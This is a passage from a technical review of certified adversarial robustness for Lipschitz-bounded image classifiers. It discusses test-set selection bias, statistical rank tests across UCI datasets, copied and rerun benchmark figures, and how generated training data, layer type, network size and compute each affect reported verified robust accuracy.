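Picking the best of ten equally good options therefore adds as much as LipNeXt's lead over BRONet. Some of the gain is real for the chosen network, which may have trained better than average. If two runs of one design disagree on 10% of the images, about a third of the gain is luck with the test images and would disappear on new images. The rest would stay with that network but disappear if someone trained the design again.

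The bias is smaller when one option is clearly best, because luck then has little influence on the choice. For each combination of layer and architecture, Trockman and Kolter tried five learning rates, spaced by factors of ten from 0.00001 to 0.1, and kept the one with the best test accuracy. The rates were far apart and 0.001 usually worked best, so the choice was probably rarely close. They also selected by test accuracy, not VRA, so any bias affects VRA only to the extent that the two scores are correlated.

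Some differences in the LipNeXt experiments are small enough that they could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, β-Abs gave a VRA of 72.9% with β at 0.5, 73.2% at 0.75 and 72.5% at 1. The best score is 0.33 points above the average of the three, about what we would expect from equally good settings if runs have a standard deviation of 0.39 points. The settings rank in the same order on CIFAR-100, but that would happen by chance one time in six. If Hu and colleagues chose their default of 0.75 from these scores, the 73.2% in their main table may be a few tenths of a point too high.

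Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set introduces the same kind of bias. A researcher who measures VRA on the test set after each of 200 epochs and reports the highest value has many chances to get a lucky result. The bias is smaller than for 200 separate runs because neighbouring checkpoints are almost the same network, especially late in training, when the weights change little. Reporting the last checkpoint avoids this bias if the researcher fixes the length of training in advance.

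Stopping early can also be a real improvement if robustness on new images peaks before training ends. To get the improvement without the bias, a researcher can set aside some training images, choose the checkpoint on those and use the test set once. On CIFAR-10, setting aside 5,000 images leaves 45,000 for training. The choice of checkpoint also becomes noisier, because a VRA near 70% measured on 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.65 points.

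A shared bias cancels only if the methods had similar chances to benefit from it. Trockman and Kolter used the same five learning rates for every layer, so the bias should be about equal and the differences between layers fairly reliable. If one group tries 20 equally good settings and another tries two, the expected biases are 0.73 and 0.22 points, so the first group gains about half a point on average without having a better method. This gap can persist even if every score comes from the same test set and code.

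### A rank test over 121 datasets

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) compares methods with statistical tests, using many datasets instead of many seeds. It introduces a way to build Lipschitz-bounded networks from a matrix factorisation and tests two versions, LDLT-R and LDLT-L, against AOL, SLL, Sandwich and an orthogonal network. The data are 121 classification problems from the UCI repository, mostly tables of measurements from fields such as physics and biology.

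Every network had four hidden layers and used the same optimiser and training rules. The experiment used four-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into four parts and uses each in turn for evaluation after training on the other three. Juston and colleagues measured clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1.

They then ranked the six methods from 1 (best) to 6 on each dataset and averaged the ranks. This stops a few datasets with very large differences from dominating the result. An overall test, the Iman–Davenport test, showed that the average ranks differed far more than chance would allow. The Nemenyi test gives the smallest gap that separates two of the methods:

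critical difference = 2.850 × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and 2.850 is the constant for six methods at the 5% level. With 121 datasets the critical difference is 0.685.

| Method | Average rank, clean accuracy | Average rank, 36/255 | Average rank, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.57 | 2.02 | 1.91 |
| LDLT-R | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.55 |
| Orthogonal | 3.83 | 3.42 | 3.47 |
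| SLL | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| LDLT-L | 2.43 | 3.79 | 4.20 |
| AOL | 5.11 | 5.64 | 5.56 |

Sandwich has the best average rank at all four radii. Its average rank is better than LDLT-R's by 0.694 at radius 36/255, barely above the critical difference, and by 0.641 at radius 1, just below it. LDLT-L ranks first for clean accuracy and fifth at every radius.

Juston and colleagues also compared each pair of methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods across all datasets by size and checks whether one method has more of the large wins than expected by chance. Six methods make 15 pairs, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance, so they tightened the thresholds with Holm's correction. Sandwich came out ahead of LDLT-R in this test at every radius, including 1.

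Their main claim is that LDLT-R improves on SLL, its closest relative. At a radius of 36/255, LDLT-R did better on 81 datasets and worse on 39, with one tie, and its advantage was significant at all four radii. On clean accuracy, it did better on 66 datasets and worse on 54, which is not a significant difference. The abstract reports a gain over SLL of 3% to 13%, but the median difference across datasets is smaller, between 1.2 and 1.9 points at the four radii.

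Their table of average scores also has a ± column, which measures how much the datasets differ in difficulty, not how much a score would change with a new seed. LDLT-L's clean accuracy, for example, is 72.2 ± 18.7. With a spread that large, the ranges for two methods overlap almost completely, even if one method wins on most datasets. The tests avoid this problem by comparing the methods on each dataset separately.

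The UCI ranking may not hold on image datasets. Juston and colleagues did not train on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet because the convolutional version of their network required too much computation. AOL comes last on the UCI data at every radius, yet AOL Large has the highest VRA at 108/255 among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated data. Sandwich beats SLL on 97 of the 121 UCI datasets at 36/255, but on CIFAR-100 SLL X-Large beats Sandwich by 1.4 points. A statistical test over datasets supports conclusions about similar datasets and training, and the large image networks use different data and training.

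Three image datasets are too few for the same tests. With six methods, the critical difference would be 4.35, while the largest possible gap in average rank is 5. For two methods, the Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below 0.25, even if one method wins on all three datasets, and it needs at least six datasets to get below 0.05. For a comparison limited to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the evidence has to come from repeated training runs and results for each image.

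## Why two reported results may not be comparable

On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, published VRAs rose from 58.4% for GloRo in 2021 to 81.7% for the largest LipNeXt in 2026. Over those years, networks grew, training got longer, and researchers began adding generated images to the training set. Any of these changes can raise a score, and a paper that presents a new layer often makes several at once. Some scores in the tables come from people other than the network's designers.

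### The published results

The tables include two versions of the network LiResNet. The first, from 2023, is a deep residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input. For the second, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) added eight large dense layers to the end, made the dense layers orthogonal and used better generated images.

The table gives VRA at 36/255. "Copied" means that later papers took the figure from earlier ones, and "rerun" means that a rival group trained the network again. Where the table lists two sizes for a network, the second is for Tiny-ImageNet.

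| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Who produced the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | not listed | no | 58.4 | – | 22.4 | its designers |
| Cayley Large (2021) | 21 | no | 61.4 | 29.2 | – | copied |
| SOC-20 (2021) | 27 | no | 62.6 | 34.8 | – | copied |
| LOT-20 (2022) | 18 | no | 64.3 | 35.2 | – | copied |
| CPL XL (2022) | 236 | no | 64.4 | 33.4 | – | copied |
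| AOL Large (2022) | 136 | no | 64.0 | 33.7 | – | copied |
| SOC-20 with curvature certificate (2022) | 40 | no | 66.5 | 38.5 | – | copied |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | 236 / 1,100 | no | 64.8 | 36.7 | 23.2 | copied, in two versions |
| Sandwich (2023) | 26 / 39 | no | – | 35.3 | 24.7 | copied |
| LiResNet (2023) | not listed | yes | 70.0 | 41.5 | 33.6 | its designers |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | no | 69.8 | 40.2 | 26.2 | rerun by Lai and colleagues |
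| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | yes | 78.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 | its designers |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | yes | 78.1 | 48.4 | – | Lai and colleagues, apparently a rerun |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 / 75 | no | 70.6 | 40.2 | 29.0 | its designers |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | yes | 78.3 | 49.1 | – | its designers |
| LipNeXt L32W1024 (2026) | 64 | no | 71.2 | 41.3 | 32.0 | its designers |
| LipNeXt L32W2048 (2026) | 256 | no | 73.2 | 44.1 | 35.0 | its designers |
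| LipNeXt L32W2048 (2026) | 256 | yes | 79.2 | 51.2 | – | its designers |
| LipNeXt L32W2896 (2026) | 512 | yes | 81.7 | 55.2 | – | its designers |

The newest rows date from January 2026, and other groups may have published higher scores since. The highest Tiny-ImageNet figure here is still 37.0%, from 2024, because the LipNeXt results there use no generated data.

### Copied and rerun figures

Lai and colleagues copied most of the older rows from the literature, but they trained LiResNet themselves, without generated data, to compare it fairly with BRONet. They report the average of three runs. The 69.8% for LiResNet that LipNeXt's main table reuses therefore comes from a competing group's training runs without generated data.

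A rerun can score lower than the original result. The LiResNet paper reports 50.1% on CIFAR-100 with generated data, but Lai and colleagues list it at 48.4% in their comparison with BRONet. BRONet's 49.1% falls between the two. The same happens at the other two radii and in clean accuracy, so whether BRONet beats LiResNet on CIFAR-100 depends on which LiResNet results we use. The two groups may have trained on different sets of generated images, which could explain the difference without any fault in the rerun.

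Copied figures can also disagree. For SLL X-Large on CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues list VRAs of 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1% at the three radii, while the 2024 table by Hu and colleagues lists 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3%. Both give a clean accuracy of 73.3%, and the cause of the difference is unclear. At 108/255, SLL X-Large ranks below AOL Large (49.0%) on the figure from Lai and colleagues but above it on the figure from Hu and colleagues.

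A result copied from another paper can also omit details that affect the comparison. The LipNeXt table for training with generated data lists seven older constructions, including "LOT" with 59 million parameters and a VRA of 76.4% on CIFAR-10. All seven figures come from an experiment in which Lai and colleagues put each type of layer into the same network. LOT needed so much memory that they could fit only two layers of it, while most of the others had twelve. Their table gives the number of layers, but the LipNeXt table omits it.

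A paper's comparison table can also leave out a higher earlier result. With generated data on CIFAR-100, the largest LipNeXt has a VRA of 28.3% at 108/255, the highest in the LipNeXt paper's table. The 2024 LiResNet reached 29.0%, but the table includes only the LiResNet versions that Lai and colleagues trained, the best of which reached 27.8%. The largest LipNeXt does beat the 2024 result at the two smaller radii, by 5.1 percentage points at 36/255 and 0.7 at 72/255.

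### What each change adds

The safest way to estimate the effect of a change is to compare two results from the same paper that differ in little else. The next table gives such comparisons for VRA at 36/255.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated data for LiResNet, as trained by Lai and colleagues | +8.3 | +8.2 | batch size, weight decay |
| Generated data for BRONet | +7.7 | +8.9 | batch size, weight decay |
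| Generated data for LipNeXt L32W2048 | +6.0 | +7.1 | not stated |
| Best type of layer instead of worst, same network | +1.9 | +1.7 | number of layers |
| Logit annealing loss for the large BRONet | +0.4 | 0.0 | nothing stated |
| BRONet with 68 million parameters instead of 37 million | +0.9 | +0.1 | details of the layers |
| LipNeXt with 256 million instead of 64 million, no generated data | +2.0 | +2.8 | nothing stated |
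| LipNeXt with 512 million instead of 256 million, generated data | +2.5 | +4.0 | nothing stated |

Generated data adds more points than any other change in the table. A network trained with it may score six or seven points higher than one trained without it, but that difference is no evidence of a better design. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 LiResNet with generated data scores 4.9 points higher than the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt without it, but LipNeXt scores higher when both use it.

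### Generated images

Generated training images usually come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. Researchers train the model on the ordinary training set, then sample millions of new pictures from it. Lai and colleagues used public collections of 4 million generated images for CIFAR-10 and 1 million for CIFAR-100. Each training step combined 256 real images with 768 generated ones.

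Adding synthetic images to BRONet's training raised the batch size, the number of images per step, from 256 to 1,024. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was also switched off because it no longer helped. The 7.7-point gain on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects all three changes together. If an epoch still means one pass through the real images, the network also processed four times as many images in its 800 epochs. A control run on real images alone, with the larger batch, no weight decay and the same number of steps, would show how much of the gain depends on the synthetic images.

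The ImageNet experiment with BRONet is closer to a controlled one, because the runs with and without generated data both used a total batch size of 1,024 and no weight decay. Adding 2 million generated images raised VRA at 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%. This 3.1-point gain is much smaller than the gain on CIFAR, probably because ImageNet already has more than a million real training images.

On CIFAR, generated images most likely help because they add variety. Over 800 epochs, a network trains on every real image 800 times. Under the same assumption about epochs, it trains on each of the 4 million generated images about 30 times, so it has less opportunity to memorise them. This fits the robust overfitting that Hu and colleagues saw when they enlarged LipNeXt without generated images.

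The gain from generated data also depends on the quality of the images and on the network trained on them. According to a comment on a public leaderboard, the 2023 LiResNet has a VRA of 66.9% without generated data, about three points below its score with it. For the 2024 version, the difference is more than eight points. That version used a better diffusion model, which scored 1.79 on CIFAR-10 instead of 3.27 on a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). It also used a larger network. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate here, but "with generated data" clearly doesn't mean the same thing in every row.

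The designers also filtered the generated images using information from outside the benchmark. An ordinary classifier, which other researchers had pretrained on 940 million photographs, scored how strongly each image matched its intended class, and the designers discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. The diffusion models were trained only on the benchmark's own training images, but the filter relied on a collection almost 19,000 times as large as CIFAR-10's training set. The filter only removes images, so it probably accounts for a small part of the gain. Still, the LipNeXt results with generated data use images from the same source, so they are not quite comparable with results from a group that generates its own images without such a filter.

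Two other papers, both summarised by Brau and colleagues, studied the amount of data directly. Altstidl and co-authors (2024) found that certified accuracy kept rising as they added generated images. Prach and Lampert (2025) found that VRA on CIFAR-10 grows logarithmically with the size of the training set, with each doubling adding about 5%.

If the 5% gain per doubling of the data means 5 percentage points, generated images must help much less than real ones. Going from 50,000 images to just over 4 million is 6.3 doublings, which would add about 32 points and take BRONet past 100%. It gained only 7.7 points, about what one and a half doublings would add. By this estimate, the 4 million generated images helped as much as roughly 95,000 extra photographs would have. The estimate is rough, because the 5% may not hold for this network or radius.

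A logarithmic relation also means that each further gain takes more resources than the last. In an example Brau and colleagues give from adversarial training, the leading CIFAR-10 model needed 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. Its developers estimate that getting near the expected ceiling of about 90% would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations.

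### The type of layer

Most papers in this field present a new way of building 1-Lipschitz layers. The seven-way experiment by Lai and colleagues is a better test of these layers than the main table, which a reader might take for a ranking of them. Lai and colleagues used the LiResNet architecture, their own loss and the generated data throughout, and changed only the convolutional layers in the middle of the network.

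| Layer | Number of layers | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 | 76.4 | 47.6 | 26.3 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 | 76.6 | 47.4 | 26.9 |
| SLL | 12 | 83 | 76.8 | 47.6 | 27.0 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 | 77.7 | 48.7 | 27.5 |
| Lipschitz-regularised (LiResNet's own) | 12 | 83 | 78.1 | 48.9 | 27.6 |
| SOC | 12 | 83 | 78.2 | 48.9 | 27.8 |
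| BRO | 12 | 68 | 78.3 | 49.1 | 27.2 |

On CIFAR-10, results for these layers differ by at most 1.9 points. In the main results table, the networks built around five of them, from Cayley Large to BRONet, range from 61.4% to 70.6% without generated data. Most of that 9.2-point spread must come from something other than the layers.

The ranking also changes in the shared network. Cayley Large is 2.9 points behind LOT-20 and 3.4 behind SLL X-Large in the main table, but in the shared network the Cayley layer is ahead of both, with half as many layers as SLL. Its low rank in the main table therefore seems to reflect the network built with it in 2021.

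The evidence is weak for Lai and colleagues' claim that BRO is the best choice overall. BRO leads SOC by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which is less than ordinary variation between runs, and it comes fourth on CIFAR-100 at 108/255.

The conditions were also not fully equal. The LOT, Cayley and Cholesky networks had fewer than twelve layers because twelve would not have fitted in memory. All seven layer types used logit annealing loss settings that Lai and colleagues had chosen in tests on a different, smaller architecture. Those settings may suit some layer types better than others, and Lai and colleagues had also designed one of the seven.

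Another experiment used equal depth and width for each method, in a small standard architecture called LipConvNet. In the narrowest version, LOT and BRO were almost level on CIFAR-100, at 35.5% and 35.4%, with SOC at 34.7%. In the widest version, BRO had 36.7%, LOT 36.1% and SOC 35.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LOT ran out of memory in all but the narrowest version. With equal depth and width, LOT certifies about as many images as BRO, so its last place in the shared network on CIFAR-10 is mostly a result of its high memory use.

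BRO's real advantage may be that it takes less computation than LOT. A BRO layer reverses its input along some directions and leaves it unchanged along the others, so its matrix is orthogonal by construction. LOT runs an iterative calculation for every matrix at every training step.

In 2024, Prach, Brau and two co-authors made a broader comparison of 1-Lipschitz layers, measuring memory use, speed and VRA. They gave each layer the same training time, so slower layers made fewer passes through the data. In another paper, Brau and colleagues report one finding from this comparison: the residual connection helps layers that have one, such as CPL and SLL. Although Brau worked on both papers, he and his colleagues decline to rank the layers, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the radius.

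### The rest of the recipe

The network around a layer can affect results more than the choice of layer. On CIFAR-100, the widest LipConvNet with BRO layers has a VRA of 36.7%, while BRONet, which uses the same type of layer and the same loss, has 40.2%. Neither used generated data, but BRONet has a different architecture and trained with a different optimiser for 800 epochs instead of 200.

On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their three changes to LiResNet one at a time. The starting network had a VRA of 35.3% at a radius of 36/255. Their loss raised it to 36.6%, a new pooling layer to 37.1%, and the BRO layers, which gave the network its name, to 37.6%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the loss. At 108/255, the loss added 1.8 points, the pooling layer 0.1 and the BRO layers 0.8. These shares might have been different if they had added the changes in another order.

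The 2024 recipe paper is about this kind of tuning. Hu and colleagues argue that most earlier papers were written to show that one new technique beats the previous best. They say that comparing techniques within a standard setup, often with architectures that were already five years old, leaves possible gains undiscovered. Hu and colleagues wanted to find the best combination instead.

The 2023 LiResNet stopped improving after about a dozen blocks, although it still couldn't overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. Researchers who tried to fix this argued that the bound for each block is slightly loose and the looseness multiplies with depth, so training has to restrain a deep network too much. They added dense layers at the end to increase capacity without more copies of the same block. They also tried blocks that combine information from distant parts of the image to imitate attention, which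 has no Lipschitz bound in its usual form.

The final network's orthogonal dense layers use a new construction based on the Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix. This construction typically takes half as long as the Cayley transform. The convolutions still use GloRo's penalty. Because the network combines two ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, we can't tell from its score which one is better.

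With the improved images, the new recipe raised VRA at 36/255 over the 2023 version by 8.1 points on CIFAR-10, 8.6 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Without generated data, the new recipe reached 69.8% on CIFAR-10 and the 2023 version 66.9%, which suggests that the architecture and training contributed about three points by themselves. The other five points came with the better, filtered images, which the larger network may also have been more able to use.

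### Size and computing time

Across different designs, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of VRA. On CIFAR-10, LOT-20 scores 64.3% with 18 million parameters, and CPL XL scores 64.4% with 236 million. On Tiny-ImageNet, the SLL network has 1.1 billion parameters and scores 1.5 points lower than Sandwich, which has 39 million.

Within one design, a larger network can do better if there is enough data, so the gain from size depends on what the network trained on. Without generated images, LipNeXt gained 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 when it grew from 64 to 256 million parameters, but Hu and colleagues found that VRA fell when they enlarged it further. With generated images, growing from 256 to 512 million parameters added 2.5 points.

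It is hard to tell how much of LipNeXt's record comes from its design and how much from its size. With generated data, its 81.7% network leads BRONet by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 but has 7.5 times as many parameters. Without generated data and at nearly equal size, LipNeXt's lead is 0.6 points, which could be chance. The main results with generated data don't include a LipNeXt of BRONet's size. Training the 64-million-parameter version on the same images would help separate the two effects.

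Parameter counts are also a poor guide to computing time. Hu and colleagues measured the time per epoch on ImageNet using a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Minutes per epoch | VRA at 36/255, no generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 | 5.3 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 | 10.5 | 37.6 |
| LipNeXt L32W4096 | about 1,000 | 8.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt L32W5792 | about 2,000 | 17.8 | 41.2 |

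The smaller LipNeXt has more than ten times as many parameters as BRONet but takes less time per epoch. It replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image and trains in a low-precision format, while BRONet uses complex numbers, which current software handles less efficiently. Comparing the two at equal size therefore gives LipNeXt far less computing time, while comparing them at equal time gives it far more parameters. On these figures, LipNeXt scores 2.7 points higher at equal time, at least when time is measured per epoch.

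Tuning a network's shape can raise its VRA even when the parameter count is fixed. Hu and colleagues trained five LipNeXt networks with a billion parameters each on 400 of the ImageNet classes and varied only the shape. At a radius of 1, VRA was 28.6% with 8 very wide layers, 30.0% with 32 layers and 28.9% with 128 narrower ones. A group that tries five shapes and reports the best can therefore gain about a point over a group that tries only one, even if both use the same parameter count.

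### A leaderboard of reported figures

A public leaderboard for certified robustness collects the highest certified accuracy that each paper reports, in separate lists by dataset, norm and radius. Unlike in an organised benchmark, nobody tests the models for the leaderboard. Probabilistic certificates are eligible if their confidence is at least 99.9%, and preprints are included in grey type. Anyone can propose an entry by editing a file and submitting the change for review.

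The list for CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255 has ten entries and is out of date. The 2024 LiResNet is at the top with 78.1% and is still marked as a preprint, although it has since appeared at a conference. The list omits BRONet, LipNeXt and several older networks, including AOL Large, CPL XL and SLL X-Large.

The list has no column for generated data. The second and third entries used it and mention it in their comments, but the leader's entry doesn't mention any. Another list on the site has a smoothing result of 81% at the larger radius of 0.25, so the best figure on this list isn't the site's highest certified accuracy at this radius. According to a note under the shorter list, the maintainers left out such results to avoid duplicates.

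According to one of the comments, the LiResNet team reran GloRo and got 60.0% instead of the published 58.4%. A paper that used the published figure as its baseline would have overstated its improvement over GloRo by 1.6 points.

### The best score or an equal budget

Hu and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that researchers should compete freely for the highest VRA rather than compare methods under the same budget. Design choices depend on each other, so a standard setup can hide the value of a technique that needs a different network or a longer training run. Their results support this argument. Researchers had been testing new layers in small standard networks for years, but the large gains came from changing the data and the architecture.

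Comparing results without equal budgets also shows how high VRA can go, which matters to someone who needs a robust classifier. They can deploy the 81.7% network without knowing whether its VRA comes from its size or its layers.

But the resulting table in the same paper can be misleading. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the new LiResNet has a certified accuracy of 53.5%, and SLL X-Large has 51.3% in the version of its results printed there. Only LiResNet was trained on generated images. When Lai and colleagues trained it without them, it reached 42.9%, more than eight points below SLL X-Large.

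Hu and colleagues warn that when a new method of Lipschitz control appears together with a larger network, readers can't tell which of the two caused the improvement. In their own experiments, they varied the components more independently. This helps separate the effects of choices within one paper, but it can't do the same for comparisons with results from other papers.

Comparing methods at an equal budget is fairer only if the budget suits the question. LOT does well at equal depth and width but badly at equal memory. LipNeXt looks only slightly better than BRONet at equal size on CIFAR-10, but much better at equal training time on ImageNet. A single official budget would favour designs that use little of that resource. It would also need a rule for tuning, since shared hyperparameters favour the method they were chosen for.

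A record score supports the claim that a VRA of that height is possible, but papers sometimes also use it to claim that a new layer is better. That second claim needs an experiment in which competing layers get the same data, the same kind of network and as much tuning, with the budget stated. Lai and colleagues came close to this with their seven-way comparison, which reduced a spread of more than nine points to less than two.

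Three of the newest networks allow a similar comparison because their training recipes are much the same. Without generated data, and with between 64 and 83 million parameters, LiResNet has a VRA of 69.8% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, BRONet 70.6% and the smaller LipNeXt 71.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet the same three score 26.2%, 29.0% and 32.0%, so the newer designs seem to improve results there. On CIFAR-10 the newer designs account for 1.4 points, while generated data and a network eight times as large add another 10.5 points to LipNeXt's score.
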